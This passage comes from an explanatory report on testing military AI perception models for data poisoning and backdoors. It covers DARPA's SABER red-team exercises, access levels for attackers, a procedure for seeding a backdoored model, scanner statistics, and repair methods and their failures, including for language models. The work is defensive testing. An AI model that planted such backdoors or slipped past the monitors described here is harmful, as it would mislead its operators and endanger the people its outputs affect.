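O'Brien also wants stronger monitoring after deployment, and Pistillo and Stix suggest how it could inform testing. A weaker but trusted model would flag suspicious answers. The testers would save the conversation up to the flagged answer and run it thousands of times in isolation to see what else the model might do. They could also change one detail of the conversation at a time until the slant disappeared. This would help them find a trigger that nobody had thought to list, but only after the model had given a bad answer in real use.

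## Trials of the whole system with red teams and operators

A model's error doesn't always harm a mission. If a drone's camera model labels a gun truck "civilian", the thermal sensor may contradict it, or the operator may look at the picture and see the gun. But the error can spread if a route planner uses the label and sends a convoy past the truck. To find out what happens, testers have to run the complete system with real crews.

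Suppose the model misreads 60% of gun trucks that carry a certain marking. A thermal detector flags half of those errors, and the operator notices 40% of the rest. The share of marked trucks that gets past everyone is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 18%

If the same contractor labelled the thermal images, the thermal detector may have learned the same false label and would then flag nothing, doubling the share to 36%.

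Software limits stop some errors. The drone that flew 20 degrees off course in an earlier example drifts sideways at about 6.8 metres a second, so a rule that turns it back 100 metres from its route would act after about 15 seconds. A rule like that can't catch a false "civilian" label, because "civilian" is a normal answer.

Human approval leaves a similar gap. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a demonstration at Fort Knox in which four ground vehicles drove and detected targets on their own, but a person had to approve any shot. Approval can protect a civilian truck that the model misclassifies as military, but it doesn't catch the opposite error, because no one is asked to approve a shot at a truck classified as civilian.

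Operators may also have little time. CBS News (2026) quotes a US officer at an exercise in Morocco as saying that a decision took three minutes when it might have taken two or three hours five years ago. A person still approved the target. If operators typically need four minutes to notice a false label, they would miss most false labels in a three-minute decision, although they would have caught most of them under the old procedure.

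Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article uses the case to illustrate the risk of mixing intelligence with open-source data. If the account is right, the analysts passed the error on, and testers would want to know what stopped the boarding.

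### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Mistake to avoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task completion | Missions that reach their goal in time, divided by all missions started | Leaving out missions that the crew broke off |
| Wrong engagements | Simulated attacks on anything that isn't a valid target | Ignoring the valid targets that the system missed |
| Time to notice | Time from the model's first wrong output to the operator's correction | Averaging only the errors that somebody noticed |
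| Fallback success | Missions that end well after the crew switches to a backup, such as manual search | Counting the switch itself as a success |

Analysts can easily understate noticing times by leaving out the errors that crews never notice. If crews notice 40 of 100 errors after a median of 30 seconds and never notice the other 60, the median for all 100 is longer than the mission.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers autonomous military vehicles and aircraft. Where a person supervises the system and can intervene, it recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person then responds effectively. It also recommends measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue. It makes sense to record the system's alerts and the person's responses separately, since better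 training won't help an operator who never gets an alert. A poisoned model may well assign high confidence to a false label and trigger no alert.

### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to develop such trials for attacks on AI. Its programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), focuses on ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. The programme page, *SABER*, states that attacks such as data poisoning "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers fully controlled the data and could see inside the model.

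DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), sets out a 24-month programme with two nine-month exercises. Each exercise contains four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Drones with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical and perhaps thermal cameras |
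| Red team's aim | Slow the vehicle on its way to a goal | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Planned location | Seattle | West Point, New York |
| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |

Companies develop the attacks and a toolkit for them, a government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks, and a blue team provides the vehicles. The attackers may use printed patches, hacking and electronic warfare to affect the AI, but they may not take over the steering directly.

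*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of slides by the programme's manager, Bastian, marks eight places where an attacker could strike. Three involve poisoning: staging scenes that the sensors record for training, breaking into the database, and altering the model itself. Another is the field, where the attacker shows the model a trigger or an adversarial patch. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that people had focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data and links around it.

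The call says that the red team will get no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model parameters in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare four levels of access. Presumably the organisers will hand over information in some runs that the red team has to steal in others. The FAQ doesn't define the levels, but these are their usual meanings:

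| Level | What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with poison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White box | The model's parameters and design | Tailor it to this model |
| Gray box | Part of that, such as the design | Tailor it to a similar model |
| Black box | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | Check whether the trigger works |
| Hidden box | No direct access to the model | Plant it and hope |

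Hidden-box poisoning isn't hopeless. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiments knew nothing about the model, and the backdoor still worked.

DARPA will judge the red team by how much it degrades both the vehicle and the decisions of the person supervising it. The attackers have to deal with several sensors at once, and the organisers will experiment with how stealthy an attack is. Language models and defence are out of scope, although the blue team will get feedback.

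The programme scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without the attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. DARPA expects R to exceed the first experiment's baseline by 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three experiments.

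R can rise without the attack doing any more harm. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows the vehicle from 10 to 6 metres a second, so P is 0.6. With T at 0.5 and C at 0.4, R is 2. If the team later cuts T and C to 0.2 each, R rises to 3, but the vehicle still travels at 6 metres a second. Commanders who want to know how much harm an attack would do should therefore look at P on its own.

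For drones, Bastian's slides appear to divide the failure rate under attack by the normal success rate. Taken literally, that would give a stronger attack a lower score, so the definition in the call for proposals is better.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports contracts of $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million for BAE Systems. The companies will develop ways to attack and assess military AI systems, although the headline describes the work as defense. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

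DARPA had planned to start in early November 2025, but the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates BAE's contract to 1 February 2026. If the 24 months began then, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. No exercise results appear to be public as of late 2026, but this is weak evidence about how the exercises are going, because much of the work is secret and DARPA must approve any publication.

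### Why a poisoning trial needs a seeded model

A red team can put up a printed patch on the morning of an exercise, but it has to add poisoned data to the training set early enough for someone to retrain the model on it.

SABER allows for this by including a working pipeline for retraining. In one example from the DARPA call, an attacker breaks into a data store and poisons a vehicle's perception model so that it does worse in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. The two or three months between experiments may also leave time for retraining. But a bidder asked whether the blue team would definitely train on the red team's poisoned data. DARPA promised to test poisoned data pipelines but beyond that offered "no guarantees necessarily". If the red team fails to get in, or the blue team doesn't retrain, the exercise won't show how a poisoned model affects a mission.

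Testing access and effect separately is better. The red team tries to get poison into the pipeline while the testers load a model they have poisoned themselves. If the red team succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts, and the poisoned model ruins 40% of missions that would otherwise have succeeded, an attempt has roughly an 8% chance of ruining such a mission. The red team's 20% success rate is probably too low for a patient adversary, who may have years instead of a week.

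The National Academies similarly recommend that testers make the model fail through a simulated backdoor attack and check that the system's monitor detects it, since nobody can test every trigger. They propose this for attacks that degrade overall performance. A monitor that compares performance with fixed limits could easily miss a few mislabelled trucks, so testers should also plant a narrow backdoor and count how often the monitor detects it.

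A seeded model is dangerous if it gets loose. It should never leave the trial, and neither should anything trained from it. A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Copy the training data to an isolated network and poison only the copy. Choose a trigger that the system won't meet by accident.
2. Train the model, convert it for the field hardware, and confirm that the backdoor still works.
3. Record the file's hash and give the file to one named person, who loads it and logs every vehicle it goes into.
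4. Disconnect those vehicles from live weapons and from the normal update system. Keep a manual stop that doesn't depend on the model.
5. Quarantine all recordings from the trial. If software labels them with the seeded model's answers and somebody adds them to the training data, the testers will have poisoned the next model.
6. Erase the seeded model, reload the original and compare its hash. Then show the vehicle the trigger again.

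The last check matters because a matching hash shows that the right file is on the disk, but the vehicle may still be running an old copy from memory.

### One trial from planning to report

In this invented trial, drone crews look for gun trucks in civilian traffic so that a friendly convoy can avoid them. A mission succeeds if the convoy arrives on time without passing within a kilometre of a gun truck that the crew hasn't reported. All shooting is simulated. The testers fly the suspect model, a clean reference model as a control, and a version of the reference model seeded to classify trucks with an orange diamond as civilian. Each mission has six gun trucks, three with the diamond.

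Before anyone flies, the team looks for ways the trial could hurt somebody. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends system-theoretic process analysis for this. The team lists the losses it wants to avoid, diagrams who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for commands that would be unsafe if they were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. It then works out what could cause them. In one case, an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network had already been through the mandatory safety reviews when experts applied the method to it. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some of the procedures for handing control between the person and the aircraft had been ambiguous, which is dangerous when a crew has to switch to its fallback.

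Twelve crews fly six missions each, two with each of the three models. Two crews fly each of the six possible orders of the models, because a crew that has just caught one false label will watch for the next. The crews know that the system may fail but not which model they have. A safety officer knows which model each crew has and can stop any flight.

| Result | Reference | Seeded | Suspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
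| Gun trucks with the diamond that the model misread | 7 of 72 | 61 of 72 | 11 of 72 |
| Gun trucks without it that the model misread | 7 of 72 | 7 of 72 | 9 of 72 |
| Misread trucks that the crew corrected | 9 of 14 | 24 of 68 | 11 of 20 |
| Median time to notice, over all errors | 70 seconds | Longer than the mission | 110 seconds |
| Simulated attacks on civilian trucks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Missions completed | 21 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
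| Missions completed after switching to manual search | 2 of 3 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 5 |

The seeded backdoor lowered mission completion by 37.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 61 if the missions are independent. The crews didn't make up for the backdoor, and they corrected only 35% of the seeded model's errors, compared with 64% of the reference model's. The testers should ask the crews why. Perhaps the same wrong label on three trucks looks more believable than one odd label in a column.

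Wrong engagements were no more common with the seeded model than with the reference, because this backdoor hides targets and doesn't create false ones. A trial that counted only wrong engagements would have shown the two models to be equally safe.

The suspect's mission completion rate was 8 points lower than the reference's, but the interval for that gap runs from about −13 to 29 points, so the trial doesn't show whether the suspect is worse. The truck counts are more useful. The suspect misread 11 trucks with the diamond and 9 without, which gives little reason to think that the diamond is its trigger, though it could still have a different one.

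The testers can get more data from the same flights by running all three models on the recordings from all 72 missions. But a replay can't show where the drone would have flown with another model, or what the crew would have done.

The report should list every mission, including those the crew broke off, with the model versions, the markings on the trucks and what the red team knew. It should also state how often the seeded backdoor worked. The backdoor in this trial worked on 85% of marked trucks, and one that works on only 20% might go unnoticed.

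### Who would run these trials

At six missions a day, the 72 missions take 12 days. A week-long SABER experiment would have room for about 42 missions. With 25 people on the range, 12 days of flying takes 300 person-days, excluding planning and analysis.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends more tests after a system enters service, with red teams and continuous monitoring, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. The guidebook says this requires a lasting commitment of staff and money and may disrupt operations.

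DARPA expects to pass SABER's methods to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, and to others. Unless the staff cuts reported by War on the Rocks are reversed, DOT&E will probably have to use the methods on only a few systems or rely on suppliers to test their own systems, and suppliers have good reason to choose mild attacks.

The National Academies concluded in 2023 that the effect of adversarial attacks on people working with AI was not well understood. They added that much of the research on attacks assumes unimpeded access to the model, which ordinary security should prevent, and that defences built for known attacks don't work against new ones. They want the Air Force to fund research on how much performance a system loses in exchange for robustness, and on whether it can keep working under attack, if necessary with direct human intervention. For red teams, they propose two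 scenarios. In the first, the adversary breaks into the network, and in the second, it uses only camouflage and concealment to influence what the model learns. Good network security helps least in the camouflage scenario, which is also easier to leave out of a trial because hackers can't stage it from their desks.

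## Deciding whether to field, repair or withdraw a model

After the scans, tests and trials, someone has to decide whether troops will use the model. The results rarely make that decision easy. A scanner may have raised an alarm that nobody can explain, or the model may have failed in dusty conditions for reasons unrelated to an attack.

### What a scan result means

Suppose that 1% of the models on offer have a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 80% of those but also raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. Scanning 10,000 models would give these results:

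| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean models | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All models | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Most alarms are false, as with rare poisoned pictures. Only 80 of the 575 are correct, so a model that sets off the scanner has a 14% chance of having a backdoor. A model that passes has about a 0.2% chance (20 in 9,425).

But nobody knows the true share. TrojAI's half-and-half mix was only a choice for testing detectors. With the same scanner, the assumed share changes the answer a great deal:

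| Assumed share of backdoored models | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | Chance after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

What the scan adds is the same in every row. An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

detection rate ÷ false alarm rate = 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16

and a clean result multiplies them by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. Two officials who disagree about the starting share can therefore still agree on how far the scan should change their minds. The threat model is the best guide to the starting share. A model whose labels came from a contractor with ties to the adversary deserves a higher figure than one that trusted staff trained on their own recordings. It makes sense to do the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible shares and see whether the decision changes.

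If a second scanner with the same error rates also gave an alarm, and its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, the 14% would rise to 72%. The second alarm adds almost no evidence if both scanners react to the same harmless shortcut.

The 80% detection rate also holds only for backdoors like those used to measure it. Hershkovitz reports that many leading detectors do little better than chance when the poisoning rate is below 1%. If a scanner caught 10% of such backdoors, with the same 5% false alarm rate, an alarm would only double the odds that a model has a backdoor, raising a 1% chance to about 2%.

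### Finding the cause of a failed test

A failed test can have several causes, and it is best to check the innocent ones first because they are more common:

1. Repeat the failure. Check the hash of the model file, the sensor settings and the conversion for field hardware, then test on new pictures.
2. Check for distribution shift. Compare the failed pictures with the training pictures for distance, light, sensor and vehicle type. If clean reference models trained on similar pictures fail as badly, a gap in the data is the likely cause.
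3. Check for wrong labels. Ask people who can't see the original labels to relabel the training pictures that most resemble the failed ones. See whether the mistakes share a marking or a labeller.
4. Check for a learned shortcut. Cover the suspicious feature in the failed pictures and add it to pictures the model gets right. If the feature alone changes the answer, look for it in the training data. If it appears there mostly in honest, correctly labelled pictures, the model probably has a natural trojan.
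5. Trace the training examples that taught the model the error.
6. Retrain without those examples, and separately without the same number of random ones, then repeat the test.

Høyheim and colleagues give an example of the fifth step in their work on software that detects network attacks. They poisoned 1% of the traffic records by setting the highest time-to-live value to 66, when genuine values ran from 62 to 64, and labelling the malicious records among them harmless. To find the trigger again, they calculated how much each of 121 features pushed the detector towards its answer:

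contribution = slope of the detector's output for that feature × the feature's value

They then used these contributions to group the records that the detector had classified as harmless. All 3,233 records in one group had the value 66, compared with only 3 of about 38,600 in the main group. An analyst who knows that time-to-live shouldn't decide whether traffic is harmless would investigate. The method needs such an analyst because it can't tell a backdoor from strong overfitting. It also needs data that contain the trigger.

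For other models, testers can use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given answer. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to trace poisoned training examples and remove their effect from the model.

Tracing often finds only part of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that retraining then fails, because the remaining examples put the backdoor into the new model. If the testers find 150 of 200 diamond-marked trucks labelled "civilian", the other 50 may be enough to recreate the backdoor. They should measure the attack success rate again after retraining. If it hasn't fallen, they have missed some poison, or the backdoor came with the pretrained model.

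### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on vetted data | The training data, a clean starting model, time and computing | Vetting can miss poison |
| Fine-tuning | A small clean dataset | Removes some backdoors and leaves others |
| Pruning | Clean data, preferably the trigger too | Can damage normal performance |
| Filtering inputs | Spare computing in the field | Leaves the backdoor in the model |
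| Unlearning | A list of the poisoned examples | The list is usually incomplete |

Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified data the most reliable remedy, and treats pruning and unlearning as ways to keep a system running until it can be retrained. That ranking is sensible, but a buyer without the training data has to use one of the other methods or buy another model.

Fine-tuning on clean examples may not disturb a backdoor, because clean examples don't contain the trigger. One TrojAI team tried a more drastic method: they trained the model on random labels until it lost both its ability to do the task and its backdoor, then retrained it on the task with a small set of correct examples.

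Pruning removes the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. Because Høyheim and colleagues had found the trigger, they could cut the connections from the time-to-live feature that the suspicious records used most. Without retraining, the detector's accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger rose from 5% to 91%, and its accuracy on malicious traffic without the trigger stayed at about 91%. But they had planted the backdoor themselves, in a small network and a single simulated dataset, so an attacker's backdoor could be harder to remove.

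An input filter is meant to detect the trigger before the model acts on it. One such filter, STRIP, alters each input and checks whether the model's answer stays unusually stable. When an ordinary picture of a truck is blended with pictures of other vehicles, the answer should vary. If the picture contains an orange diamond that triggers the answer "civilian", the answer may stay the same despite the blending. Repeating the check for every picture takes time that a drone crew may not have.

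Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of known poisoned examples without full retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on CIFAR-10 and found that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. One method kept its accuracy when unlearning 2,500 false labels, but not 5,000. Schoepf and Foster developed a method for cases where the defender has identified only some of the poisoned examples. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on.

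### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

In TrojAI's mitigation rounds, the testers gave each team's software a model without revealing whether it had a backdoor. The software returned a repaired model, sometimes with a filter for its inputs, and the testers measured it on clean and triggered data they had kept back. Reese and colleagues report the results as fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

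A perfect repair scores 1. Suppose a model starts with 95% attack success and 94% accuracy. A repair that leaves 5% attack success and 85% accuracy scores 0.86, as does one that leaves 10% attack success and 90% accuracy. A unit facing an enemy who knows the trigger might prefer the first repair, while a unit that mostly sees ordinary traffic might prefer the second, so buyers should ask for attack success and accuracy separately.

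These are the results for image classifiers in June 2024:

| Method | Remaining attack success | Clean accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the model's activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Elsewhere, Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94. Either score would be excellent, but the team trained both of its methods on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and few buyers have such a collection. The methods also used 300 clean pictures for comparison. In a separate test of the correction method, using pictures from another domain raised the attack success rate after correction from 18% to 29%.

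Language models were much harder to repair. The leaderboard measured their ordinary ability with MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers, on which guessing scores about 25%. These are four of the seven entries from late 2024:

| Entry | Remaining attack success | MMLU score, all models | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest fidelity | 66.3% | 57.8% | 0.52 |
| Second highest | 58.6% | 52.3% | 0.51 |
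| Entry labelled as an example | 76.1% | 59.1% | 0.45 |
| Lowest remaining attack success | 40.5% | 25.1% | 0.30 |

The entry that weakened the backdoors most left the models no better than guessing. The leading entry preserved most of the models' ability, but the backdoors still worked about two-thirds of the time.

Even the leader's fidelity score of 0.52 probably overstates its success. For clean models, the formula counts the attack as fully removed, so software can score close to 1 on them by leaving them unchanged. Judging from the averages, about four in ten models in the round were probably clean. If so, the leader's fidelity on the backdoored models was only about 0.2.

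### What evaluations from 2025 and 2026 add

A buyer who repairs every model a scanner flags will mostly repair clean ones. In the first example, 495 of the 575 flagged models had no backdoor, so the effect of repair on clean models matters.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran eight repairs on backdoored image classifiers and on twins trained the same way but with at most ten poisoned pictures, too few for the backdoor to work. Seven repairs lowered the twins' accuracy, from 0.13 percentage points for ordinary fine-tuning to 5.70 for a method called I-BAU, and the eighth ruined them. Fine-pruning, which combines pruning and fine-tuning, lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with clean data equal to 1% of the training set and by 0.28 points with 100%.

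Xu and colleagues also explain why some repairs seem to improve a model. BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, trains the models for three of its sixteen attacks with a learning rate that never falls. As a result, the models don't reach their best accuracy, and later fine-tuning raises it. When they corrected only this setting for one attack, three repairs went from raising the twins' accuracy by 1.84 points on average to lowering it by 0.78. A rise in accuracy after a repair is therefore poor evidence that the repair removed anything harmful.

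As with directed label flips, average accuracy can hide damage to one class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared six repairs, each using clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table shows their averages for a simple patch backdoor on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Repair | Remaining attack success | Change in overall accuracy | Loss in the worst class |
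| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 1.8% | −0.6 points | 13.7 points |
| Fine-pruning | 3.7% | −0.6 points | 16 points |
| Distillation from a fine-tuned copy (NAD) | 0.9% | −9.0 points | 30.3 points |
| Pruning of sensitive neurons (ANP) | 5.7% | −1.9 points | 52 points |
| Unlearning of simulated triggers (I-BAU) | 0.8% | −4.6 points | 29 points |
| Moving the weights away from their old values (D3) | 2.1% | −7.7 points | 29.7 points |

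With a different backdoor, D3 cut attack success to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, but accuracy on one class fell by 25 points. In a vehicle classifier, that class could be ambulances. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so chance explains part of the smaller losses, but it is very unlikely to explain a loss of 52 points.

Song and colleagues saved several versions of each repaired model and chose the most accurate one with an attack success rate of 10% or less. Many buyers won't be able to do this, because they can't measure that rate without finding the trigger. Even when models were chosen this way, fine-tuning and NAD failed on all three datasets against a backdoor whose trigger varied from picture to picture.

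The evidence is hard to compare across studies. *SoK* (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and, according to Song and colleagues, found large differences in the papers' methods, measures and assumptions. Most of the evidence on language models still comes from small ones. For example, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares repairs on two models with 4 billion parameters.

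### Fielding a model with limits

Reese and colleagues recommend filtering inputs and monitoring the model while it is in use, because a repair may leave part of a backdoor behind. Someone who needs a model that may be poisoned can reduce the possible harm in five ways.

The model's tasks should be restricted. It can sort recordings for people to review, where a wrong label wastes time, but no one should rely on it alone to judge whether a road is safe. It should also be used only in conditions that the test data covered.

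**Add a second, independent model.** Suppose that both models are right about 94% of trucks and make independent errors. They will disagree on

2 × 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 11%

of ordinary trucks, or about 113 in every 1,000, and a person has to check those. When a diamond makes the first model call a military truck civilian, the second should disagree 94% of the time. This fails if both models share poisoned labels or a poisoned pretrained model. Until someone has checked a disputed truck, the safest rule is that the convoy avoids it and nobody shoots at it.

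If staff check 200 random answers a week from a model with 94% accuracy, they should expect 12 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. An alarm set to go off above 22 errors will rarely do so by chance, and it will usually catch a fall to 85% accuracy, which means about 30 errors. It won't catch a pattern as small as three errors on trucks marked with a diamond, so staff should also group errors by marking, place and vehicle type, and decide in advance how many similar errors will suspend the model.

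The unit needs to test its fallback. In the invented trial, crews completed only 11 of the 23 missions in which they switched to manual search partway through. Crews need to practise the switch, and the unit has to keep enough people who can do the work without the model.

Testers should retest a model after every update, especially if it has been repaired. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which backdoors suppressed by a repair came back. Before updating the model itself, testers can apply the update to a copy and try the known trigger again.

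### What the choice depends on

The alternative to a suspect model is often slower work by tired people, who also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews complete 70% of missions with manual search, 88% with a clean model, and 50% with a backdoored one whose trigger the enemy is using. Fielding the model gains 18 percentage points if it is clean and loses 20 if it isn't. On average, fielding it completes more missions as long as the chance of a backdoor is below

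18 / (18 + 20) ≈ 47%

The 14% chance after an alarm is well below that, so this calculation favours fielding a model that has just failed a scan. But it treats all failed missions alike. When manual search fails, the convoy may only be late. When a backdoor hides gun trucks, the convoy may drive into them. If the commander counts each mission lost to the backdoor as five times as bad, the limit falls to

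18 / (18 + 5 × 20) ≈ 15%

and the choice becomes very close. The average also hides the worst day, when the trigger is on every truck and every drone with that model misreads them. Keeping some crews on manual search limits this loss.

Withdrawing a model also has disadvantages. Hershkovitz warns that the mere suspicion of poisoning can make leaders slow their decisions or abandon AI tools, and so lose speed and analytical advantage. An adversary could therefore benefit from falsely claiming to have poisoned a model. An unsupported claim should prompt more tests, and the model can stay in use under restrictions in the meantime.

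| What the testers found | Reasonable choice |
| --- | --- |
| A scanner alarm, but no working trigger and no extra loss | Field with limits and keep testing |
| Poor performance from a gap in the training data | Restrict the model to conditions it handles, then retrain |
| A working trigger, with the training data available | Withdraw, remove the poison and retrain |
| A working trigger, without the training data | Replace the model, and use a repaired copy with an input filter only if having no system would be worse |
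| A natural shortcut that an enemy could exploit | Treat it as a backdoor in the field, but don't accuse the supplier |

### What the law asks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pretrained components. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives new start dates for high-risk duties: 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as some policing and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

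The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If border police also use an army's vehicle classifier, the exemption does not cover that use.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. Article 36 doesn't mention poisoning or prescribe tests, but lawyers need evidence of how a weapon's model behaves, including with likely triggers, to judge whether the weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians. Lawyers and testers should also agree before fielding a model which updates will require a new review, because there is no fixed rule for when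 a retrained model needs one.
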